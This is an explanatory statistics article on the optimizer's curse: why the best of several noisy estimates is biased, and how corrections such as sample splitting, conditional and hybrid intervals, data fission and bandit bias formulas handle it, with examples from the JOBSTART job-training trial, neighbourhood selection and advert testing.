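When two estimates are normally distributed, no formula can combine them into an estimate of the better true value that is right on average. This can be proved using only the shapes of two graphs.

Let the options have true values μ₁ and μ₂ and estimates z₁ and z₂, with independent normal errors that have a standard deviation of 1. An estimator is any rule T that turns z₁ and z₂ into one number. Its average, E(T), adds up T(z₁, z₂) over all possible pairs, weighted by how likely each pair is. The true values affect only the weights, which are proportional to e raised to the power

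−(z₁ − μ₁)²/2 − (z₂ − μ₂)²/2

If μ₁ increases slightly, each weight changes at a rate of (z₁ − μ₁) times itself. So the slope of E(T) with respect to μ₁ is

average of T × (z₁ − μ₁)

This slope always exists and changes continuously, so the graph of E(T) against μ₁ is smooth. This is because |z₁ − μ₁| is less than e^(z₁ − μ₁) + e^(μ₁ − z₁), and multiplying a normal curve by either exponential gives a multiple of a normal curve centred one unit to the side. T has a finite average under these shifted curves too, since an unbiased estimator must have a finite average for all true values.

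If μ₂ is fixed at 0, the graph of the larger true value against μ₁ stays at 0 until μ₁ reaches 0, then rises with a slope of 1. E(T) is a smooth function of μ₁, so it can't follow that corner and must differ from the larger true value somewhere. The average of the higher estimate, for instance, is 0.56 above the corner and approaches the two straight lines on either side.

Van Hasselt credits the result for two normal distributions to Saul Blumenthal and Arthur Cohen in 1968. In 1985 Dhariyal, Sharma and Krishnamoorthy extended it to any number of options and to other distributions, including the exponential family, a large class that includes the normal distribution and many distributions of counts. *Impossibility Results for Nondifferentiable Functionals* (Hirano and Porter, 2009) covers correlated normal errors, rules that use random numbers, and any target with a kink, such as the expected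 outcome under the better of two treatments.

More data shrinks the bias. But Hirano and Porter prove that when the gap between the options is about the size of the remaining noise, no estimator's bias becomes negligible compared with that noise.

A small bias is possible, but only with a large variance. Doss and Sethuraman (1989), in *The Price of Bias Reduction when there is no Unbiased Estimate*, proved that if the bias of a sequence of estimators tends to zero, the variance must tend to infinity. According to Hirano and Porter, the variance does so at all true values, including those where one option is far ahead and the ordinary maximum works well.

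Requiring an estimator to be unbiased only in the easy cases doesn't solve the problem either. *A Bias-Accuracy-Privacy Trilemma for Statistical Estimation* (2023) proves that E(T) is analytic in an exponential family, so its values on any interval determine it everywhere. If an estimator is right on average whenever option 1 leads by at least one unit, its average is μ₁ in all those cases and therefore in every other case, including those where option 2 is better.

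The theorem assumes that the researcher fixes the number of measurements in advance. *Online Learning of Noisy Data with Kernels* (Cesa-Bianchi, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2010) revives a technique from the early 1960s that avoids this assumption. Polynomials of a true value are easy to estimate without bias, because the product of two independent measurements equals, on average, the square of the true value, and products of more measurements give higher powers. A continuous function on an interval is the limit of a sequence of polynomials. The researcher draws a random number N, takes N measurements, estimates the difference between the Nth polynomial and the one before it, and divides by the probability of drawing N. On average, the result equals the function of the true value, because the differences add up to the function.

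Unbiased estimation of a maximum is impractical because the maximum has a kink where the best options tie. For yes-or-no data, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues cite a proof that if both an unbiased estimate and the number of measurements it uses have finite variance, the quantity being estimated must have a continuous slope. The slope of a maximum jumps at the kink, so either the estimate or the number of measurements must have infinite variance.

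### Splitting the data errs in the other direction

*Sample splitting* means choosing the option on one part of the data and valuing it on another. Errors in the second part have no connection with the choice, so the estimate is unbiased for whichever option won. But the winner isn't always the best option. If w(i) is the probability that option i wins on the first part, the split estimate averages

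w(1)μ(1) + w(2)μ(2) + … + w(n)μ(n)

which is a weighted average of the true values and can't exceed the highest of them. Van Hasselt proves that it is strictly lower whenever an inferior option has some chance of winning. If all the options are equally good, no choice is wrong and splitting is unbiased, in just the case where the highest estimate is most inflated.

In the earlier example, option A was worth 1, option B was worth 0, and each estimate's error had a standard deviation of 1. Suppose each estimate is the average of two measurements whose errors have a standard deviation of √2. On the first measurements alone, A's lead over B averages 1 with a standard deviation of 2, so A scores higher 69% of the time. The second measurement of the option that scored higher averages 0.69, which is 0.31 below the best true value. The higher of the two full estimates averages only 0.20 above the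 best true value.

| Gap between true values | Bias of the highest estimate | Bias of splitting in half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.56 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | +0.35 | −0.20 |
| 1 | +0.20 | −0.31 |
| 2 | +0.05 | −0.32 |
| 3 | +0.01 | −0.20 |

The two biases are equal in size at a gap of about 0.75, and at larger gaps splitting has the larger bias. The bias from splitting is greatest, at −0.34, when the gap is about 1.5. Two-fold cross-validation, which swaps the roles of the halves and averages the two results, makes the estimate less variable but does not change the bias.

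These figures compare each estimate with the value of the best option. Someone about to adopt the winner cares instead about the true value of the chosen option, which averages 0.76 at a gap of 1. The highest estimate is 0.44 above that average. The split estimate is only 0.07 below it, because it describes a choice made with half the data. Varma and Simon compared their estimates with the error of the classifier they had actually tuned, which is why nested cross-validation looks much better in their paper than in van Hasselt's.

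Van Hasselt also proves that in some problems every variant of cross-validation has a larger bias than the highest estimate. In one of two experiments where this happened, an advertiser splits 300,000 visitors equally among 30 adverts whose true click rates are evenly spaced between 2% and 5%. The highest measured rate was the most accurate estimate of the best rate, and even leave-one-out cross-validation had a larger bias. With 3,000 adverts, each had only 100 visitors, and the highest measured rate became the least accurate estimate.

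He proposes a variant that reverses the usual proportions, choosing an advert on a small part of the data and estimating its value on the rest. Its estimates vary less, but it chooses badly. In its extreme form, it chooses using a single visitor per advert. The error of this version stayed at about 1.3 percentage points with 30, 300 or 3,000 adverts. It mostly chooses adverts whose single visitor happened to click, and their true rates average about 3.7%, 1.3 points below the best. It ranked last with 30 adverts and rose close to first with 3,000 only because the other methods had become much worse.

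In the other experiment, van Hasselt fitted polynomials of different degrees to 81 noisy points on a curve and estimated the error of the best degree. The winning degree's ordinary cross-validation estimate was off by 0.018 on average, while nested leave-one-out was too pessimistic by 0.190. In tuning problems, cross-validation often makes each setting look a little worse than it is, because it trains on slightly less data than the final model will have. Picking the best setting makes that setting look better than it is. Varma and Simon call these effects "inherent bias" and "parameter selection bias" and point out that they can partly cancel. In the experiment on noise, training on less data did not make the settings look worse, so it could not offset the luck of the best setting.

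Van Hasselt advises computing both estimates and trusting them more if they are close. He warns against averaging them, since either may be far worse than the other. Researchers who want to show that a tuned method beats a rival have a reason to prefer the split estimate even when it is less accurate, because its bias works against their claim.

### Compromise estimators

Taking the highest estimate gives a value that is too high, and splitting gives one that is too low, so several researchers have looked for something in between. Waltz and Okhrin (2022) compare the main proposals in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing*.

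The *weighted estimator*, which D'Eramo and colleagues introduced in 2016, averages all the options' estimates. Each option's weight is the probability that it would come out highest if someone drew new estimates from normal curves centred on the current ones. If two estimates are equal, each gets half the weight, and a clear leader gets nearly all of it. The estimator's bias lies between the bias from splitting the data and the bias from taking the highest estimate. Users can't adjust where in that range it falls, and calculating the weights for many options is slow.

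Waltz and Okhrin propose the *two-sample-test estimator*, which tests whether each option is significantly worse than the leader, discards those that are, and averages the rest. The user sets the significance level. At 0.5, only the leader remains, so the result is the highest estimate. As the level falls toward zero, more options are kept and the result approaches a plain average, which varies little but is much too low if the options differ. Blumenthal and Cohen had already studied a "hybrid" of this kind in *Estimation of the Larger of the Two Normal Means* (1968). It averages two estimates when they are close and takes the higher one otherwise.

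The next table shows these estimators applied to the two-option example, with the test at the 5% significance level. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error, which reflects both bias and variance.

| Estimator | Bias, gap 0 | Bias, gap 1 | Bias, gap 2 | Typical error, gap 0 | Typical error, gap 1 | Typical error, gap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | +0.56 | +0.20 | +0.05 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
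| Two-fold cross-validation | 0.00 | −0.31 | −0.32 | 1.15 | 1.26 | 1.35 |
| Weighted | +0.40 | +0.04 | −0.08 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Two-sample test | +0.15 | −0.22 | −0.32 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 1.16 |

Cross-validation has the largest typical error at every gap between the options, even at zero, where it has no bias. The test does best when the options are equal, because averaging them is then correct, and loses accuracy when a real difference is too small to be significant. The weighted estimator never does badly here, but it removes less than a third of the bias when the options are tied. With many options, the highest estimate's bias grows, and the other methods would compare better with it.

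A different compromise, called maxmin, splits each option's data into several parts, takes the lowest part average for each option, and then picks the highest of these. Using more parts lowers the result. The user can change the bias only in steps, by adding or removing a part, and each part has less data than the full set.

A Bayesian alternative is to calculate the posterior average of the highest true value. With a flat prior, this makes the bias worse. In the two-option example with equal true values, the bias rises from 0.56 to 0.80, because the calculation adds the remaining uncertainty about both options to estimates that already differ by luck. A bounded prior can help. Van Hasselt takes two options that each succeed half the time, observes each twice, and assumes beforehand that all success rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The Bayesian estimate averages 0.658. He concludes that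 it is more biased than the higher observed rate, whose average he gives as 21/32 (0.656). The correct average is 22/32 (0.688), so the Bayesian estimate is less biased.

### The expected best of n runs

Researchers who tune language-processing models often report only the best run, which makes a method look better the more runs they try. In 2019 Jesse Dodge and others proposed reporting the *expected* best score on the validation data (the data used for tuning) for each possible number of runs. A reader who can do only five runs can then see what best score to expect.

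The expected best score of n runs has an unbiased estimator. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns the highest true value. The expected best score is an average over random draws, like the expected maximum received by a person who sees each day's payoffs before choosing. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, calculate the estimate by listing every set of n runs among those completed, taking the best score in each set, and averaging. If three runs scored 80, 82 and 87, the pairs have best scores of 82, 87 and 87, so the estimated expected best of two is 85.3.

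The 2019 method allows the same run to appear twice in a pair, which lowers the estimate to 84.6. Tang and colleagues prove that the method's estimate is too low on average whenever n is more than one and the scores vary. In one of their simulations, this bias reversed the ranking of two text classifiers for budgets of 20 to 25 runs. They also tested a common way of computing 95% confidence intervals, by resampling from 50 completed runs. The intervals for the expected best of 20 runs contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

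Neither version corrects for the optimizer's curse, because both estimate the best validation score, not the true performance of the setting that achieved it. If every setting has a true error of 50% and the researcher measures each on its own 40 independent samples, the expected lowest error is about 45.5% for two settings and 38% for ten. The curve improves with every run even though no setting is better than another. It shows how much a method's validation score depends on tuning, but the researcher still needs separate data to measure the tuned model's error.

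Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared the two methods and a third, which is biased even further downward. In simulations the unbiased method varied most, and the 2019 method had the smallest average squared error. They also tuned two sentiment classifiers 100 times each, drew 15 to 30 of those runs at random, and checked how often each method ranked the classifiers differently from the ranking based on all 100 runs. The unbiased method picked the wrong classifier most often. When n equals the number of completed runs, it returns the best score observed, so one lucky run can decide the comparison. The biased methods give some weight to the other runs, and since they underestimate both classifiers, part of their bias probably cancels in the comparison.

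## Valuing the best of several job-training programmes

In many trials, all the data have been used to choose the winner, so none are left to test it separately. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2018) show in *Inference on Winners* how to correct the winner's estimated effect using those same data.

The main example Andrews and colleagues use is JOBSTART, a trial of job training for young Americans who had dropped out of high school. Between 1985 and 1988, 13 sites randomly assigned applicants to a control group or to a programme of classes, occupational training and help with finding a job. Researchers compared the two groups' earnings in the third and fourth years. At 12 sites the estimated effect ranged from −$1,417 to $2,093, and none of the estimates was statistically significant. At the Center for Employment Training (CET) in San Jose, the 84 people offered the programme earned an average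 of $6,547 more than the 83 in the control group, who averaged $12,362. The estimate has a standard error of about $1,496. Andrews and colleagues had to infer the standard errors because the trial's report gave only significance levels and the original data no longer exist in usable form.

A second trial, of single mothers, also found large effects at San Jose. The US Department of Labor then had 12 other sites copy the programme and recruited participants from 1995 to 1999. Over the same two years, these participants earned $1,135 less than their control group, with a standard error of $1,315. Evaluators judged that only four sites had followed the San Jose model closely, and participants at those sites earned $1,556 less than their control group, with a standard error of $2,607.

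The optimizer's curse is an obvious possible explanation, since San Jose had the best of 13 noisy results. Andrews and colleagues simulated trials with JOBSTART's standard errors and with true effects a little over half as spread out as the estimates, because part of the spread in the estimates is error. The winning estimate was too high in nearly 90% of runs, typically by almost $2,000. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, contained the winner's true effect less than 82% of the time.

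### The estimate of a site that won

The correction accounts for the fact that San Jose won. Suppose its true effect is μ and its estimate has a normal error with standard deviation σ. With the other 12 estimates held fixed, San Jose wins only if its estimate is above the highest of them, c = $2,093. Given that it won, its estimate therefore follows a normal curve centred on μ with everything below c cut off. The other sites' true effects don't affect this curve, because the errors at different sites are independent.

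Let Φ(z) be the chance that a standard normal draw falls below z. The chance that the winner's estimate is x or more is then

Φ((μ − x)/σ) / Φ((μ − c)/σ)

The corrected estimate is the value of μ that makes this chance one half, which puts the observed result at the median of the cut-off curve. Only one value does this, because the chance rises steadily with μ. The observed result lies above the median of its true distribution half the time, and the corrected estimate is too high in exactly those cases. The estimate is therefore equally likely to be too high or too low, which statisticians call *median-unbiased*. The 95% interval contains every μ for which the chance is between 2.5% and 97.5%.

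San Jose's estimated effect of $6,547 was three standard errors above the runner-up's $2,093. If San Jose's true effect were $6,544, its estimate would exceed $6,547 in 49.9% of trials and $2,093 in 99.9%, so half of the trials above $2,093 would also be above $6,547. The corrected estimate is therefore $6,544, a reduction of $3. The confidence interval changes from $3,615–$9,479 to $3,485–$9,478.

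If another site had scored $6,397, only $150 less than San Jose, the corrected estimate for San Jose would be about −$3,700, with an interval from −$48,700 to $8,100. A site with a very low true effect hardly ever wins, but when it does it wins by very little, because the normal curve falls steeply so far from its centre. A narrow win is therefore what such a site would produce if it won at all. The method doesn't account for how unlikely that win would have been, so it can't rule out that San Jose's true effect is very low.

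If the lead is g standard errors and g is small, the lower end of the interval is about 3.7/g standard errors below the estimate. For a lead of 0.1 standard errors, that is 37 standard errors. All very small values of g are about equally likely, so the average of 1/g is infinite, and so is the average length of the interval. Zrnic and Fithian (2022) point out in *Locally Simultaneous Inference* that Kivaranovic and Leeb proved this for a range of selection problems.

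### Right for this winner, or right on average

The intervals above are *conditionally* valid. They contain San Jose's true effect in 95% of the repetitions of the trial in which San Jose wins. An *unconditionally* valid interval contains the winner's true effect in 95% of all repetitions, whichever site wins.

In the earlier example, options A and B have true values of 1 and 0 and standard errors of 1. The ordinary 95% interval misses the chosen option's true value 3.6% of the time when A wins and 9.4% of the time when B wins. Weighted by how often each wins, the average is exactly 5%. The average miss rate is always 5% with two independent estimates of equal precision, even though the interval's centre is too high on average. With more options, the average miss rate can differ from 5%.

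Andrews and colleagues recommend unconditional validity unless there is a reason to care about particular winners, such as when a government could copy only some of the sites or when journals publish a trial only if certain treatments win.

The simplest unconditional method is the *projection* interval. It widens all 13 intervals until there is a 95% chance that every one contains its true value. The winner's interval then contains its true value at least 95% of the time, however anyone picked the winner. For JOBSTART, the interval extends 2.88 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. For 50 independent options, it would extend 3.28. The drawback is that the interval is just as wide when one option is far ahead.

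The *hybrid* method of Andrews and colleagues starts with a projection interval that contains the true effect 99.5% of the time. It then applies the conditional method, but assumes that the true effect lies inside that interval, which stops the estimate and the final interval from going toward minus infinity. A small adjustment to the percentiles keeps the overall coverage at 95%. The table compares the methods for the real trial and for the imagined near tie.

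| Method | Estimate, runner-up at $2,093 | 95% interval | Estimate, runner-up at $6,397 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | $6,547 | $3,615 to $9,479 | $6,547 | $3,615 to $9,479 |
| Conditional | $6,544 | $3,485 to $9,478 | −$3,700 | −$48,700 to $8,100 |
| Projection | $6,547 | $2,232 to $10,862 | $6,547 | $2,232 to $10,862 |
| Hybrid | $6,545 | $3,420 to $9,538 | $1,460 | $1,240 to $8,220 |

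In the near tie, the hybrid estimate is close to the bottom of its interval, because only the limit from the first step keeps it from being lower. This makes it a poor single figure for planning, though the interval is still useful.

### Why the copies failed

Andrews and colleagues also calculated what the copies should have shown if their true effect had equalled San Jose's. After the conditional correction, the result for all 12 sites should have fallen between $2,609 and $10,449 in 95% of cases, and the result for the four faithful sites between $634 and $12,436. Both actual results were negative, so the curse alone doesn't explain them. This conclusion would change only if the inferred standard errors were at least 1.72 times as large, but San Jose's effect would then not have been significant at the 1% level, which contradicts the trial's report.

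The copies ran in other cities, with other staff and employers, so even a perfect estimate of San Jose's effect would not have been an estimate of their effects. The evaluators pointed to San Jose's close ties with local employers and its high-wage labour market.

Empirical Bayes with a normal prior lowers San Jose's estimate much further, to roughly $2,950, because it gives that estimate a weight of about 0.38. The result at the four faithful sites is then not very surprising. But a normal prior shrinks an exceptional site's estimate too much, as it did Clemente's, and Andrews and colleagues doubt that 13 sites are enough to estimate a prior. The second San Jose trial is also evidence of a large effect. The two corrections differ because the conditional method adjusts only for San Jose having beaten the others, while the Bayesian one also accounts for how plausible such a large effect is.

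### Why an unbiased estimate needs new data

Putter and Rubinstein proved in *On Estimating the Mean of a Selected Population* (1968) that no estimator of the chosen option's true value is right on average when the errors are normal. The earlier argument about the highest true value relied on a kink that is absent here, so this result needs a different proof.

If two options have estimates with standard errors of 1 and true values δ apart, the winning estimate is too high on average by √2 times the height of the standard bell curve at δ/√2. An unbiased estimator would have to subtract a correction that averages exactly this much for every δ. The correction can depend on D, the observed difference between the estimates, which varies around δ with a standard deviation of √2. Averaging over D smooths the correction with a bell curve of that width. The required average, as a function of δ, is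 itself a bell curve of the same width, so the correction before smoothing would have to be a spike of zero width, infinite when the estimates tie and zero otherwise. No real estimator can apply such a correction.

The median-unbiased estimate gets around this only in the sense that it is equally likely to be too high or too low. Its average is infinitely low because its downward corrections are occasionally enormous, and its interval is infinitely long on average for the same reason.

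A second trial of the winner solves the problem. Its result, y, is unbiased, but using y alone wastes the first trial. Cohen and Sackrowitz (1989), in *Two Stage Conditionally Unbiased Estimators of the Selected Mean*, found the most precise estimate that uses both and is still unbiased for whichever option won. If the two trials are the same size and m is the average of their results, the estimate is

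m − s × φ(a)/Φ(a), where s = σ/√2 and a = (m − c)/s

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and c is again the runner-up's score. The formula gives the average of y over all pairs of results that have the same m and a first result above c.

Suppose a second San Jose trial had found an effect of $5,000. With the actual runner-up at $2,093, the subtraction is about $1 and the estimate is $5,773, almost exactly the plain average of the two trials. If the runner-up had instead been at $6,397, the estimate would be about $4,500, lower than either trial's result. In that case San Jose's first result had to exceed $6,397 for it to get a second trial, and it only just did, which suggests that the true effect is well below $6,397.

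### Ways of dividing the information

Splitting the original data would avoid the need for a second trial, but it would leave less data for choosing the site. In the JOBSTART simulations, the site chosen using half the data had a true effect $514 lower on average than the site chosen using all of it, a drop of more than a quarter. Splitting also requires the individual records, which no longer exist for JOBSTART.

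*Data fission* can divide a single published figure. Leiner, Duan and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Data fission*. For an estimate X with a normal error of known standard deviation σ, the analyst draws a random number Z from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same standard deviation, and forms

X + Z and X − Z

The covariance of these two numbers is the variance of X minus the variance of Z, which is zero. Since they are jointly normal, they are independent. The analyst can choose the winner using the first number for each programme and value it using the second, as if the data had come in two halves.

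Fission adds no information. An even division gives each part twice the variance of X, the same as splitting the data in half. For an uneven division, the analyst can use X + τZ and X − Z/τ. With τ = 0.5, the first part keeps 80% of the information and the second 20%. In the example of A and B, the analyst then picks A 74% of the time, compared with 69% for an even division and 76% with all the data. But the standard error of the valuation rises to 2.2, from 1.4 with an even division.

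The method depends on knowing σ. If the analyst sets it too low, the two parts stay positively correlated and some of the curse remains. This would be a concern for JOBSTART, whose standard errors were inferred. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) notes that the negative binomial, a common model for overdispersed counts, also needs a scale parameter that analysts rarely know. Counts that follow a Poisson distribution are easier to split, because the analyst can assign each event to one of two piles by coin toss and the two totals are independent. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2024) object in *Discussion of "Data fission"* that Leiner and colleagues give independent splits only for normal and Poisson data. Their own method, data thinning, covers many more distributions.

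Zrnic and Fithian use all the data to choose the winner, rather than dividing it. Their *locally simultaneous* intervals resemble projection intervals but allow only for the options that could plausibly have won. For two options and 90% intervals, they use part of the permitted error to test whether the runner-up could plausibly have won. If the lead is less than about 7.9 standard errors, the interval extends 1.95 standard errors either side. If the lead is larger, it extends 1.67, barely more than the uncorrected 1.645. A refined version of the interval is never wider than the projection interval. But 7.9 standard errors is a very large lead, so the gain is small with few options. It should be larger when a long list contains many options with no real chance of winning. Like projection, the method is valid on average over winners, not for each one.

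### Choosing neighbourhoods

The same methods have led to a dispute over where families should move. The Opportunity Atlas, by Raj Chetty and others, estimates how much children from poor families in each American census tract (a small statistical area) earn as adults. Bergman, Chetty and others used it to pick roughly the top third of tracts around Seattle, and ran an experiment that helped families with housing vouchers move there.

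Andrews and colleagues repeated this kind of selection in the 50 largest commuting zones. The raw estimates put children in the selected tracts 12.25 percentile points higher in the national income ranking than children in the average tract where voucher families lived. The hybrid estimate averaged 10.27 points, and every hybrid interval was above zero. The conditional intervals averaged about 20 points in length and included zero in 22 of the 50 zones, because there are an enormous number of ways to pick a third of the tracts and many of them scored almost as well as the selected set.

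The Atlas's own correction, shrinkage with a normal prior, produced unreliable 95% intervals. In simulations, they contained the true value between 1% and a little over 80% of the time, depending on the zone. They were least reliable where the true values were furthest from a normal distribution.

Petrou-Zeniou and Shaikh (2024), in *Inference on Multiple Winners with Applications to Microcredit and Economic Mobility*, built confidence intervals for individual tracts, designed to be correct all at once while allowing only for tracts that were likely to be selected. They found that most of the selected tracts could have no advantage, and concluded that the selection reflects "noise rather than signal". Mogstad and others had earlier found that the data give little information about how individual Seattle tracts rank.

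The two findings are compatible. Suppose each of 100 tracts has a true advantage of 1 point and an independent error of 2 points. Hardly any single tract would be distinguishable from zero, but their average would have a standard error of 0.2 and be clearly positive. Failing to rule out zero for a tract does not show that its advantage is zero, so the tests do not justify the "noise" conclusion. The answer of Andrews and colleagues applies to families spread evenly over the selected tracts, but each family moves to only one. It also assumes that children who move in do as well as those who already live there.

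### When a correction pays

Berman and colleagues compared nine corrections in simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 people. When the treatments were equal, two-fold cross-validation gave the least biased estimate of the winner's value. It also did well when the true difference between the treatments was 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of individual outcomes. At 0.8 standard deviations, the uncorrected average was best, because the better treatment nearly always won and correcting only added variance.

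That added variance can change a decision. When a company tests a new web page against a well-tuned old one, a corrected estimate may be closer to the truth on average but too uncertain to justify switching.

Berman and colleagues also simulated tests like those on a commercial platform, Optimizely, with 5,700 visitors, two to ten versions, and no effect at all from 82% of the versions. Cross-validation had the least bias when there were few versions. Shrinkage had the smallest squared error with few versions, and with more versions the bootstrap did. (The bootstrap redraws the data many times, picks a winner each time, and subtracts the average amount by which the winners beat their own scores in the original data.)

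Their recommendations based on the size of the difference don't carry over directly to larger experiments, because the curse depends on how large the difference is relative to the sampling error. When people are split into two groups, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is 0.6 standard errors of a group's average with 20 people in total, but about 11 with 5,700.

### When a wrong model supplies the estimates

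All these corrections assume that each estimate is unbiased before anyone chooses. Averages from a randomized trial meet this assumption, but predictions from a model often don't. Bastani and colleagues found that 53 of the 55 papers in their sample used a model's predictions to value the policy they recommended, and 35 used the same model that had chosen it. Others trained a second model on separate data. This removes the effect of random error, but both models can be wrong in the same way.

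Suppose a treatment's benefit rises in a straight line from 0 at no dose to 100 at 99% of the maximum dose, then drops to 0 at the maximum. An analyst has unlimited data on doses chosen at random and fits a straight line through zero. The line predicts a benefit of 99.5 at the maximum dose, so the analyst recommends that dose, but its true benefit is 0. The line is off by only about 6 points in a typical case, so it would pass an accuracy test. A second analyst with fresh data would fit the same line and make the same wrong prediction.

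More flexible models can go wrong too, because they need a penalty on complexity to keep their predictions stable. Suppose nearly all past refugees went to city B, and some trait, such as years of schooling, helps people find work equally in cities A and B. The data can't show whether the trait matters everywhere or only in B, so a penalised model splits the effect between the two explanations. As a result, it wrongly predicts that people with little schooling would do better in A, and it repeats this error on every new sample.

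To see how large such errors could be, Bastani and colleagues simulated assigning refugees to 43 American locations. They made each person's chance of a job depend on the person and on the place, but not on the match between them, so no reassignment could raise average employment. They trained models on 33,000 refugees and used them to place 1,000 more. The models predicted gains of around 60%, within the 22% to 75% range reported in published studies of refugee matching. Retraining on resampled data reduced the false gains for some models but not for others.

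A safer method counts only the refugees who happened to go where the new policy would have sent them, and gives more weight to those who were unlikely to go there. It is unbiased because it uses real outcomes, but with 43 locations only a few dozen of the 1,000 refugees count, so the result is very noisy. The simulation shows that the usual evaluation would show a gain whether or not matching works, but it does not show that real refugee matching fails. In 2026, after seeing the criticism, Bansak and others, who wrote one of the original studies, produced new estimates of the gains that don't rely on a model's predictions.

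## Testing adverts with an algorithm that favours the leader

The JOBSTART researchers decided in advance how many people would enter the programme at each site. An online advertiser can instead show the better-performing advert more often as the test runs. Such *adaptive sampling*, in which earlier results determine what to measure next, makes each advert's average too low in the long run, but the highest average is usually still too high.

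Statisticians call the advertiser's problem a *multi-armed bandit*, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines, or "arms", with unknown average payouts and has to choose one for each play. The machine with the best record looks like the best choice, but the gambler learns about the others only by playing them. Most bandit algorithms are designed to keep the total regret over all the plays low.

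The *greedy* rule always shows the advert with the highest average so far. It can get stuck on a mediocre advert, so a variant called ε-greedy picks an advert at random for a small share of showings, such as one in ten.

*Upper confidence bound* (UCB) rules add a bonus to each advert's average and show the advert with the highest total. In UCB1, a standard version, the bonus is √(2 log t/n), where t is the number of showings so far and n is how many of those were of that advert. After 1,000 showings, the bonus is 0.37 for an advert with 100 showings and 0.12 for one with 900, so the rule keeps returning to adverts it has tried less.

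*Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, starts with a prior for each advert's click rate. Before each showing, it draws one random value from every advert's posterior distribution and shows the advert with the highest draw. An advert's chance of being shown therefore equals the probability, given the data and the prior, that it has the highest click rate.

### Two adverts and three showings

Suppose users click on each of two adverts, A and B, half the time. A greedy algorithm shows each advert once, then gives the third showing to the one that is ahead, flipping a coin if they are tied. The table gives each advert's final clicks per showing, averaged over the coin flip and the result of the third showing. Its four rows, one for each pair of first results, are equally likely.

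| First two showings | A's average | B's average | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click on A only | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Click on B only | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Clicks on both | 0.875 | 0.875 | 1 |
| No clicks | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Overall | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.6875 |

If only A gets a click, its average is 1. The algorithm shows A again, and the average either stays at 1 or falls to 0.5, so the effect of A's good luck tends to shrink. If only B gets a click, A's average is 0 and stays there, because the algorithm never shows A again. Another showing would have raised A's average to an expected 0.25, and the errors in the two rows would then have cancelled out. The errors in the tied rows do cancel out, because the coin flip doesn't depend on the results.

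Each advert's observed click rate therefore averages 0.4375, although its true rate is 0.5. The higher of the two observed rates averages 0.6875, because it belongs to whichever advert was luckier. If the advertiser had decided in advance which advert to show third, each observed rate would have averaged 0.5 and the higher of the two 0.75, so favouring the leader removes only a quarter of the winner's excess over the true rate.

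The clicks themselves are not biased. Over many tests, A gets an average of 1.5 showings and 0.75 clicks, or one click for every two showings. But A's click rate averages 0.625 in the tests that show it twice and 0.25 in the tests that show it once. Averaging the rates across tests gives both kinds of test equal weight.

This reasoning gives a general formula. The algorithm decides to show an advert before it knows the result, so each showing adds the true click rate μ on average. If an advert ends with N showings and an average of m, its total clicks, N × m, therefore average μ × E(N). The covariance of m and N is E(N × m) − E(N) × E(m), which equals E(N) × (μ − E(m)). Rearranging gives

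E(m) − μ = −Cov(m, N)/E(N)

In the example, the covariance is 0.09375 and N averages 1.5, so the bias is −0.0625. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) prove in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* that the formula holds even if the results determine when the test ends.

### When every average is too low

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that if the algorithm meets two conditions, each option's observed average is, in expectation, no higher than its true value. The result holds for any number of options and any fixed number of rounds, and beyond those two conditions it requires only that the true values be finite.

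One condition, called "Exploit", is that raising an advert's average, with everything else the same, including the number of showings, must not stop the algorithm from showing it. The other is "independence of irrelevant options". When the algorithm passes over an advert, that advert's results must not affect which of the others it shows. A rule that switches to an old, reliable advert whenever A does badly breaks this second condition. With only two options, Exploit is enough.

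The average is exactly right only if the number of times an advert is shown doesn't depend on its own results. Greedy, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling all meet the conditions, as does lil' UCB, a UCB rule designed to find the best option quickly.

The size of the bias depends on how much an advert's own results affect its chance of another showing. If the algorithm in the three-showing example gives ties to A instead of flipping a coin, and the click rates are a and b, then A's bias is −½a(1 − a)b and B's is −½b(1 − b)(1 − a). If both click rates are 10%, A's average is 0.45 percentage points too low and B's is 4.05 points too low. If both are 90%, the two figures swap. Nie and colleagues derive these formulas but describe the two cases the wrong way round.

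They also simulated three options with true values of 2, 1.5 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for each result. All three averages were too low. Under lil' UCB, the bias in the best option's average soon disappeared. It persisted under the greedy rule, because an unlucky start can make the algorithm abandon the best option for good.

With five options and 100 rounds, at least three of the five averages were too low in 59% to 74% of trials, depending on the algorithm. If each average had been too low half the time, independently of the others, this would have happened in 50% of trials.

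### What an underestimate costs a search engine

Xu, Qin and Liu studied this bias in *Estimation Bias in Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms for Search Advertising* (2013) because search engines use click rates to set prices. In their model, the engine first runs a bandit algorithm to learn the click rates. It then scores each advert by multiplying its bid by its estimated click rate, and shows the advert with the highest score. For each click, the winner pays the runner-up's score divided by the winner's click rate.

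Suppose the winner has a click rate of 5%, and the runner-up bids $1.50 with a click rate of 4%. The runner-up's score is 6 cents, so the winner pays $1.20 a click and the engine earns 6 cents per showing on average. If the engine underestimates the runner-up's click rate at 3.5%, the price falls to $1.05 and the engine earns 5.25 cents.

A UCB rule tends to leave underestimates in place because it gives underestimated adverts few showings. It shows overestimated adverts more often, which corrects their estimates. Xu and colleagues derived a bound on the lost revenue that does not fall to zero as the learning stage grows longer, and the loss also persisted in their simulations.

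### Stopping early and reporting the winner

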